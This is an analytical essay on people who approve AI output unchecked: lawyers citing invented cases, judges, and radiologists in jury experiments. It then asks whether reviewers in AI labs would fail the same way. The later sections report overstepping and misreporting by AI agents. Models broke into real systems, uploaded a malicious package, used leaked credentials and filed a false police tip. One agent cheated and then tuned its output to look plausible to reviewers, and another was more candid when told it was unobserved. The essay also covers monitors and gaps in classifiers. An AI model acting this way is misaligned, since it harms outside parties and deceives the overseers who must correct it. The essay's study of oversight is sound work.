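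In 2026, a Louisiana lawyer's law clerk caught made-up quotations in a first draft, so the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations. The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing invented cases and then cited more, as Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports.

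These lawyers knew that the AI made things up, and at least two of them knew that a court was watching. By the acceptance rule, they should have checked its output. The New York lawyer may have thought he had, because he put it through three rounds of AI review. In that case, he had stopped wrongly trusting the first AI's answer only to wrongly trust the second's. Repeat offenders are also unusual. Pfefferkorn found only five among her 114 cases, one of whom was responsible for four incidents in 30 days, so their behavior may reflect a few troubled practices more than lawyers in general.

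Lawyers' failures to catch invented cases don't look much like the lapses in vigilance experiments. A minute's work is almost certain to expose an invented case, so lawyers who check should miss almost none. Complacency, in which people check less and less because nothing bad has happened so far, may carry over from the laboratory. After ten AI-drafted briefs with no invented cases, a lawyer may check the eleventh less carefully.

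### Judges who signed AI errors

Federal judges in the United States earn a fixed salary rather than fees, keep their posts for life, and are immune from suits over their rulings, yet some have also issued rulings containing unchecked AI output. In July 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi blocked a state law on teaching about diversity with an order that cited a nonexistent appeals decision, quoted invented passages of the law, and attributed statements to fictitious people. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the court said that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the draft should never have reached the docket. The court called the errors clerical, but in October 2026 the appeals court disagreed and gave the case to another judge. A federal judge in New Jersey also withdrew an opinion in July 2025, and later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT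 for the research.

Payment by volume and fear of malpractice suits can't have caused the judges' errors, so neither is necessary for rubber-stamping. But a defender of the incentive account could still argue that incentives explain these errors, because the judges had a crowded docket and little to lose personally. The arrangements that free them from billing also free them from fines. Their most obvious similarity to the lawyers is delegation, since in both courts a junior person used the AI and the draft went out without an adequate check.

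### Whether sanctions deter

The largest penalties have grown since the first well-known case. Vaquill summarises several of the orders, and the table adds the California and New York cases described above.

| Case | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill* | November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, of which 90 days served |
| California appeal | 2025 | $10,000 |
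| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, including any award of the opponent's fees |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (the New York trademark case) | February and October 2026 | The client lost the case by default, and the lawyer owed $38,878 in fees and costs |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | June 2026 | $2,500 for each lawyer, and six months' suspension from the court |

The typical penalty is much smaller. Only 158 of the 587 US entries for lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment is $3,000. Professional sanctions such as suspension appear in 116 entries. Some records are incomplete, but a lawyer who gets caught evidently has a good chance of receiving only a warning.

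Fines alone probably would not keep lawyers checking, though *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* holds that the penalties are severe enough to do so. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a draft contains an invented case and a 50% chance that the court would notice it. If she then had a 27% chance of paying $3,000, her expected fine would be about $20. Looking up 60 citations at a minute each would take an hour, and an hour is worth far more than $20 to most lawyers.

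Publicity may deter lawyers more than fines do. A Hawaii lawyer fined $100 told 404 Media that news coverage of the fine had hurt business and that an opposing lawyer had brought it up in court. If publicity would cost a lawyer $50,000 in lost clients, the expected loss in the same example is $1,250, and an hour of checking is clearly worthwhile.

Judges also go easier on lawyers who confess. A federal appeals court that imposed a $2,500 penalty wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The court in *Couvrette* objected to what it called a cover-up, in which lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supposedly supported. Rewarding honesty is sensible, but it means that some of the headline penalties are for what the lawyer did after being caught, and that a lawyer who intends to confess at once has less to fear from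 not checking.

Recorded cases rose steeply while the largest penalties were growing, but have since begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19% in six months. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter. Robert reports that Charlotin credits the decline to better AI, not sanctions.

The latest figures will rise, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but he had only 117 cases for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. The database lists court decisions, which can come long after the filing. In *Flycatcher*, the first brief dates from June 2025 and the decision from February 2026. A drop in spring 2026 may therefore reflect what lawyers did the previous autumn.

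A more basic problem is that the count depends on four quantities, and deterrence affects mainly one of them:

recorded cases = A × h × m × d

The number of recorded cases is A × h × m × d, where A is the number of filings that people draft with AI, h is the share of those drafts that contain invented material, m is the share of the flawed drafts that get filed uncorrected, and d is the share of those filings that a court notices and writes about. Sanctions are meant to lower m. If they halved it while the use of AI tripled, recorded cases would still rise by half, and sanctions would seem to have failed. Better software could also make sanctions seem to have worked, because halving h would halve recorded cases even if lawyers were as careless as before.

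Nobody knows A, the missing denominator, but it is growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Researchers also disagree about h. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT and found that newer ones did not consistently invent fewer legal citations. Charlotin could still be right if lawyers have moved to tools that search real databases before answering.

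Courts catch only some fake citations, and the detection rate is probably changing. On one Friday in March 2026, six US courts issued opinions that noted fake citations or quotations, four of them in lawyers' filings. Many more go unrecorded, according to Reason's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026), because courts don't spot them, don't mention them, or issue rulings that never reach a searchable database. Most state trial court decisions don't result in a detailed written order. Judges who have read about invented citations are more likely to look for them, which raises the detection rate and makes the problem seem to grow. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he does not track all fake citations.

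Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves avoids some of these difficulties. Both groups gained access to better AI, but only lawyers can lose a licence. If sanctions had made lawyers much more careful, their share of the cases should have fallen. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn counted 114 US cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented people, so lawyers had 42%. Subtracting these from Vaquill's count a year later leaves 473 new cases for lawyers and 725 for self-represented people, so lawyers had 39% of the new cases. This small change is evidence against a large deterrent effect on lawyers alone, though their use of AI may have grown faster than the public's, and the two counts define the groups slightly differently.

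A court could get a better answer by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each month, before and after it announced a tougher penalty. That would measure how often lawyers cite invented cases, including those nobody complains about. The filings should also show whether lawyers had begun to read the cases they cite or only to confirm that the cases exist.

### When checking uses up the time saved

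In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that AI often has little value to lawyers once they have properly checked its output. He defines a tool's net value as the time and money it saves minus what it takes to verify its output. Because lawyers' duties to the court require them to verify everything, he expects any gain in efficiency to bring a matching increase in the need for verification.

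Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of an AI that does ten hours of research and produces 25 citations, which a lawyer could easily spend eight hours checking. If the AI had saved her eight hours, she would break even at about 19 minutes per citation. Confirming that each case exists, at a minute apiece, would take 25 minutes and leave most of the saving intact. Reading each case for 20 minutes would take more than eight hours, so she would have spent less time without the AI.

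The paradox therefore depends on how thorough the check has to be, and Yuvaraj means a thorough one. He offers the argument as a hypothesis, and *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the legal site Slaw, criticizes it for lacking new evidence. The reasoning also has a gap. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj says that verification becomes more important as people trust AI more, because mistakes then do more harm. But a more important check doesn't necessarily take longer. Reading twenty-five cases takes the same time whether the AI wrote the draft in a minute or an hour. A lawyer who researches by hand also has to read the cases she cites, so some of that time isn't added by using AI.

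If Yuvaraj is right, the incentive account is much stronger. If a full check takes as much time as the AI saves, lawyers save time with it only by skipping the check. A firm that charges a flat fee and expects AI to make its lawyers faster is in effect asking them to skip it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes a similar point about other jobs, citing a study in which service workers failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

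But this explains why lawyers didn't read real cases better than it explains why they cited invented ones, since checking that a case exists takes minutes. An analysis of 3,609 errors in Charlotin's database, reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as misrepresentations of real ones and 20% as false quotations. The true share of misrepresentations is probably higher, because an opponent can expose an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to show that it doesn't support the argument. Misrepresentations were also the hardest errors for every software system that *Who Checks the Citations?* tested.

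Limits of attention could matter much more for these errors. A tired lawyer can read a real decision and miss that a helpful sentence comes from the dissent. Court records can't show how often that happens, because courts seldom write about it.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

The law gives lawyers hardly any reason to defer to AI, because a lawyer risks nothing by deleting a citation to a case she can't find. A radiologist does take a risk when she dismisses an AI's finding, because if the finding was real, the patient's lawyer can tell the jury that the software had flagged what she missed.

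In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, 1,334 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied what, if anything, an AI had found, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

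| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| The AI found it | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| The AI found it, but half of its positive results are wrong | 48.8 | 73.1 |

Overruling a correct AI raised the share who blamed the radiologist by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI missed the abnormality too, the share didn't change significantly in either case. So a radiologist who thinks a flagged scan is normal can protect herself by going along with the AI. If the AI was wrong, the patient has unnecessary tests and some worry. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Baird on how patients and everyone who pays for health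 care bear the cost. The experiment didn't include a radiologist sued over a false alarm, so it doesn't show how much blame that would bring.

Agreeing with the AI gives the radiologist no such protection when it leaves a scan unmarked. Jurors blamed her about as much as if there had been no AI, so she still has the usual legal reason to search the scan. They blamed her less when they learned that only 1% of the AI's negative results are wrong. In the brain-bleed case, 34% then sided with the patient, two-fifths fewer than when there was no AI. Telling jurors about a low error rate is an obvious tactic for the defence. If this works in real trials, it reduces the penalty for missing what the AI missed, an error that readers in Taib's mammogram experiment often made.

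Deferring to an AI can be reasonable. If its alerts are nearly always right, a doctor who dismisses one needs a good reason, and jurors may blame her because they assume she had none. Jurors were more forgiving in the brain-bleed case when they learned that half of the alerts are false. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people think of AI as magic until someone tells them its error rate.

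Jurors favour doctors who agree with AI in treatment decisions as well. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a cancer drug or an unusual one, and participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

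Among the 1,202 US participants, a doctor who followed the AI's advice scored 0.42 points higher than one who gave the same dose against its advice. For the standard dose, the scores were 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 against its advice. For the unusual dose, they were 5.16 and 4.74. These comparisons hold the dose constant because a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose also departed from standard care, which could explain much of the gap between 5.45 and 4.74.

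That is a modest advantage on a seven-point scale, but the German results suggest it isn't confined to laypeople. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians. The physicians gave 6.03 to the doctor who accepted advice to use the standard dose and 5.31 to the one who rejected it.

All these participants read a short story online, without hearing lawyers or witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims also settle before trial, so the experiments measure first impressions of blame, not what a radiologist would pay. They still matter for how radiologists behave, because doctors and insurers have to guess what a jury would think when they decide how to work and whether to settle.

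In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether a different workflow could reduce the penalty for disagreeing with AI. They had 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct alert about a brain bleed. When she had read the scan once, after seeing the alert, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When she had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did, close to the 56% who blamed a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment.

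This rewards care, since a radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer has to form her own view. But the second reading takes time, as Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), and he leaves each practice to decide whether the protection is worth it. The gain per scan may be small. If one scan in 20,000 led to a trial like this and losing it cost $1 million, cutting the chance of losing by 22 percentage points would save $11 a scan. Most of that would go to the insurer, while the radiologist paid by volume would give up the time.

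The radiologist could also get the protection without reading the scan carefully. The jurors knew only that she had read it twice, so a five-second glance recorded as a first reading might have impressed them just as much. The jury experiment did not cover a radiologist who changes her mind. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who had already given a correct reading switched to the AI's wrong one in about a third of cases. A hospital that recorded first readings would have written proof of every such switch, which the patient's lawyer could show to the jury. That might make radiologists stick to their own reading more often, including when the AI is right.

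## Whether reviewers inside AI laboratories would fail in the same way

Radiologists and lawyers can lose money, reputation or a licence for approving an AI error, but some still do. The companies that build AI also rely on staff to check it. Engineers review code written by AI agents, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists these reviews among the measures that can block a harmful action. Researchers read transcripts, which record what a model did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. If doctors can't reliably catch the mistakes of a tool that marks mammograms, it seems natural to expect these reviewers to do worse with a system that works by itself for a day.

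### The argument from harder work

Philosophers call this an a fortiori argument, meaning that what holds in an easier case should hold all the more in a harder one. It goes like this:

1. Licensed professionals who are liable for their mistakes miss many AI errors in work they know well.
2. People who oversee advanced AI have outputs to check that are harder to judge.
3. So they will miss a larger share of the AI's errors.

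The conclusion follows only if whatever makes professionals miss errors also affects reviewers in laboratories. In the invented hospital, better working conditions cut radiologists' miss rate from 40% to 25%. A laboratory that already had such conditions would start at 25%, and its reviewers would miss more than the original 40% only if the harder work added more than 15 points. That could easily happen, but it needs evidence. If the laboratory shared the hospital's original conditions, it would start at 40%, and any extra difficulty would push its miss rate above the hospital's.

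The first premise is also weaker than it sounds. Many of the high miss rates come from test sets that researchers built to contain many AI errors, and the radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI too little weight. Against the second premise, work that is harder to do isn't always harder to check. An engineer can run a program to see whether it works, while a radiologist has no similar way to check a reading of a mammogram.

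Mitchell and colleagues come closest to defending the argument. They start from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They think this applies to AI agents, which produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Those developers are probably the closest match to laboratory staff outside the laboratories. But a laboratory could adopt most of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, so their evidence doesn't show that its reviewers must fail.

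Hiroki Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* argues that human review becomes nominal where anyone may submit material and AI makes submissions easy to produce, as at courts and patent offices. Naito exempts work that people can verify mechanically, and hospitals that use AI for diagnosis, because a fixed staff works through a caseload that the hospital controls. The paper isn't about laboratories, but a laboratory seems to qualify for both exemptions, since it decides how many agents to run and can test much of what they write. This doesn't settle whether its reviewers would fail, because radiologists on a fixed staff miss AI errors even without a flood of submissions. A laboratory could still avoid one cause of failure in the courts by limiting how much its agents submit for review.

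### Volume and review capacity

Naito's argument rests on a simple condition. Reviewers can examine everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time one output takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Ten reviewers with 30 hours a week each have 300 hours. If an output takes 15 minutes, they can review 1,200 a week. If the agents produce 2,400, half of the outputs go unread, or each gets half the time it needs.

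Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and his simulations use assumed figures. The required depth of review is also partly a choice, so an employer can always nominally meet the condition by asking for a shallower check. Meeting it would not guarantee that reviewers catch the errors either. Taib's mammogram readers had no quota, and they still missed more cancers when the AI had missed them first.

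The condition is more useful for thinking about growth. If V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year while the laboratory adds a fixed number of reviewers, the work eventually exceeds their capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. If staffing is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers once delays this by ln 2/ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate of the work. The delay is 2.6 years if the work grows by 30% a year, and one year if it doubles annually.

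Work in laboratories may be growing faster than that. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating how AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had estimated for a previous model a few months earlier. These are informal self-reports, and productivity doesn't measure how many outputs await review. But if output per person did double in a few months, doubling the number of reviewers would keep up with that growth for only a few more months. Claude, Anthropic's AI, already wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude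 AI is building itself faster than expected*.

Transcripts are even further beyond what people can read. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. To look for others, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At one minute each, reading all 481 million would take about 4,000 people a year, and reading only the flagged ones would take 77. In a minute, a person could read only a small part of the runs behind the four incidents, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

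A laboratory can reduce V by running fewer agents or by limiting how many outputs each reviewer gets. It can also raise C by using AI to review AI. In Naito's equations, the work V never exceeds the capacity C if C starts out sufficient and grows by at least the same percentage as V. But Naito objects that somebody then has to verify the AI reviewer. Even a rich laboratory can't keep all the speed it gains from agents and also have people read everything they produce.

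### Pay, liability and time

Pay is the easiest condition to change. A laboratory can put reviewers on a salary and judge them on the errors they catch, so that checking slowly doesn't lower their income. It would still have to avoid promoting whoever shipped the most. Higher pay may not improve detection much, since the chance to double an hour's pay did little to improve it among fact-checkers who saw an AI's verdict.

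An engineer who approves a bad code change has no professional licence to lose and no patient who can sue. If incentives explain rubber-stamping, she should be less careful than a radiologist. She also has less reason to defer to the AI to protect herself, because no jury will ask why she overruled it. A laboratory could record who approved each change and hold that person responsible. But if the result is a break-in at another company, or something much worse, the harm would far exceed any fine an employee could pay, so personal liability alone can't give her the right incentive.

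A laboratory could also give its reviewers more time immediately. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. After promotion, examiners search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less valid on average. This is some of the clearest evidence that professionals do worse work when they have less time. But more time may help only modestly, because in Rosbach's study, removing a ten-second limit didn't reduce the number of correct judgements that pathologists changed after wrong AI advice.

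### Rare errors and planted ones

The errors that laboratories most want to catch are much rarer than cancers in a screening clinic. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's findings about its Mythos Preview model, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and behaving in a clearly dishonest way in fewer than one in 500,000. These figures include only what the monitoring caught. Ordinary bugs are presumably far more common, so code reviewers regularly find errors, but practice at finding bugs may not help them notice sabotage.

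If one output in 10,000 contains an error, the simplest incentive model requires a reward of 5,000 per correct output to keep a reviewer at half effort, so even a rich company would look for another method.

Automated filtering is the obvious way to help the reviewer. Suppose one output in 10,000 breaks a rule, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million outputs, it sends her 10,089, of which 90 are real violations. She now has about 1% of the reading to do, and nearly one item in a hundred is a real target, which weakens the prevalence effect and reduces V. But the other ten violations never reach her, so she can't catch them however careful she is. Filtering also doesn't always make targets common. In Anthropic's large scan, the four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one run for every 1.3 million transcripts that the first stage flagged.

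Laboratories have an advantage over hospitals in planting errors to keep reviewers alert, because an engineer can plant a flaw in a code change and block the change before it takes effect. They can also reuse transcripts of real misbehaviour. But they can't plant a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Becker's students got better mainly at finding targets that resembled the added ones. Anthropic's tests of models had a similar gap, because before the break-ins it had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets.

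### Errors that are hard to see, and output that persuades

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that a review of their outputs doesn't detect. A laboratory can do more about this than a hospital can, because it owns the model. After the break-ins, Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence in the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points to see whether their behaviour changed. They also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works. These checks took weeks of specialist work on a few transcripts. The evidence from the activations was weak, and the researchers didn't find a single root cause for the model's faulty reasoning.

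The largest difference between a laboratory and a clinic may be that a language model's output can be persuasive in a way that a mark on a mammogram can't. Developers commonly train these models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If reviewers approve wrong answers that look right, and a developer trains the next model on those approvals, that model will produce more such answers, and adding reviewers who miss the same errors would strengthen the loop.

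Some evidence suggests that AI agents can tailor their output to satisfy a reviewer. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, describes an agent that cheated on a task, reasoned about human review, and then widened a confidence interval so that the result would "look plausible". This is a second-hand account of one case.

Anthropic reports that it had told its Mythos 5 model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup connected the model to the real internet. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that none of this was real. Anthropic later tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. The monitor would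 have missed this incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, so this may not be a case of a model writing for its reviewers, though its reasoning could still mislead them. However, when the researchers questioned the model about the incident, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that outside observers wouldn't see the answer.

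The same investigation suggests a partial remedy. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, without the story that led up to it, and the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. If people respond in the same way, a reviewer should look at what an agent did before reading its explanation. On sentences that an AI had misjudged, fact-checkers who saw evidence without the AI's verdict did no worse than people working alone. A laboratory can cheaply arrange its screens this way, but a more capable model might also choose actions that look innocent.

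### Whether laboratories are free of hurry

Anthropic's own reports suggest that even a well-funded laboratory's staff don't always have enough time for review. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Anthropic began to search its own records. The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (Fortune, 2026) and found three incidents. Anthropic says it used an AI agent for this search partly because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

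Wanting to warn the public quickly is a better motive than wanting to clear a queue, but it had the same effect on the checking.

Competition adds a less creditable pressure to move quickly, although companies can resist it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June. He thinks this delay for safety probably sacrificed a significant part of a lead of several months. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic also gave up some speed by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch unintended actions.

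Some insiders think the companies give up too little for safety. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, wrote when he resigned that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These are serious warnings about the companies' direction from people who would know, but they don't show how long an engineer spends reviewing a code change.

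Outside reviews don't fill that gap. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic found its own evidence more reassuring than METR did, which could reflect hurry, self-interest or an honest disagreement over data that is hard to interpret.

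Readers can't easily judge whether reviewers inside AI laboratories would fail in the same way. METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, though it removed nothing.

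### Cases where nobody looked

Rubber-stamping requires somebody to approve something. In many of the failures that Anthropic has disclosed, it seems that nobody was looking at all.

The best-known example began on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip from an invented witness. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable. They had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

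Nothing in these accounts suggests that an employee read the tip and let it through. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic found the tip through a review of its transcripts, which began in July with security tests and later expanded to tasks on live websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the findings into four kinds of behaviour, including the use of a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. The company judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal.

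Other failures went unnoticed for longer. The fourth break-in happened in January 2026 and went undetected until August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's risk report, mentions an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. The Next Web's headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* apparently refers to the same gap. The risk report also disclosed a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

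In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz uses the break-ins to question one of Anthropic's main arguments, that a model planning serious harm would probably reveal itself in monitored transcripts. He argues that Anthropic overlooked the break-ins until events at OpenAI led it to search. He overstates slightly in saying that Claude had internet access in all 141,006 runs, since Anthropic says only that it could have had access. His objection still holds, because reviewers can't detect a model's plans in transcripts they don't read.

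Neither account of rubber-stamping explains these failures well. Limited attention can't explain why someone missed a transcript that was never on their screen, and reviewers' pay and quotas aren't to blame if there was no reviewer. The closest comparison is Cigna, whose doctors denied claims without opening the files, although those doctors did sign the denials. Someone at Anthropic had, in effect, decided what to monitor, and a company can change that kind of decision.

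Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Search Engine Journal reports that when Anthropic tested its new safeguards, they blocked all of the October cases. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so blocking them is the minimum such a system should do. The person who gets the alerts may also still learn to dismiss them.

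### Cases where someone looked

Anthropic's mistakes in the investigation itself are closer to what happens in hospitals. The incomplete first search resembles an omission error, because the AI agent left out transcripts that staff didn't see until August, when they were assembling material for METR.

The other mistake resembles a commission error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The main evidence was that Claude kept writing that they were. By September, after a closer look, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and that it had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. The company now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said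 it believed.

These were specialists in AI behaviour studying the most serious incidents their company had disclosed, and they knew the public would read their conclusions. They already had the right transcripts, so they didn't have to watch for a rare signal. They still accepted the AI's explanation despite contrary evidence in the same file. This is the best evidence in the laboratories' own records for the a fortiori argument. But it is a single case, and the company attributes it to haste. The staff corrected themselves when they had several more weeks and better methods, as the incentive account would predict.

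One of the October cases is harder to classify. A researcher at Anthropic was using Mythos 5 for internal work when it found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token. The model used one to query a database without paying the usual fee. The published account doesn't establish whether the researcher saw this step, approved it or was doing something else.

The disclosed cases can't show which kind of failure is more common. Anthropic found them by searching transcripts for unusual behaviour, which works well for finding events that nobody had examined. Such a search would seldom find a flawed code change that an engineer skimmed and approved, because an approved change looks like ordinary work. If such approvals are frequent, they could outnumber the reported incidents.

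Data on how often people approve an agent's requests wouldn't settle the question either. Many agents ask for permission before taking certain steps, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that users stop reading the requests closely. But a user who approves 95 requests in 100 may be reading every one, if 95 of them are harmless. The useful number is how often people approve requests they should have refused. A laboratory could measure this by inserting harmful requests into its engineers' ordinary work, disabled so that approving them does nothing. It could then give similar engineers the same requests and a free afternoon to examine them.
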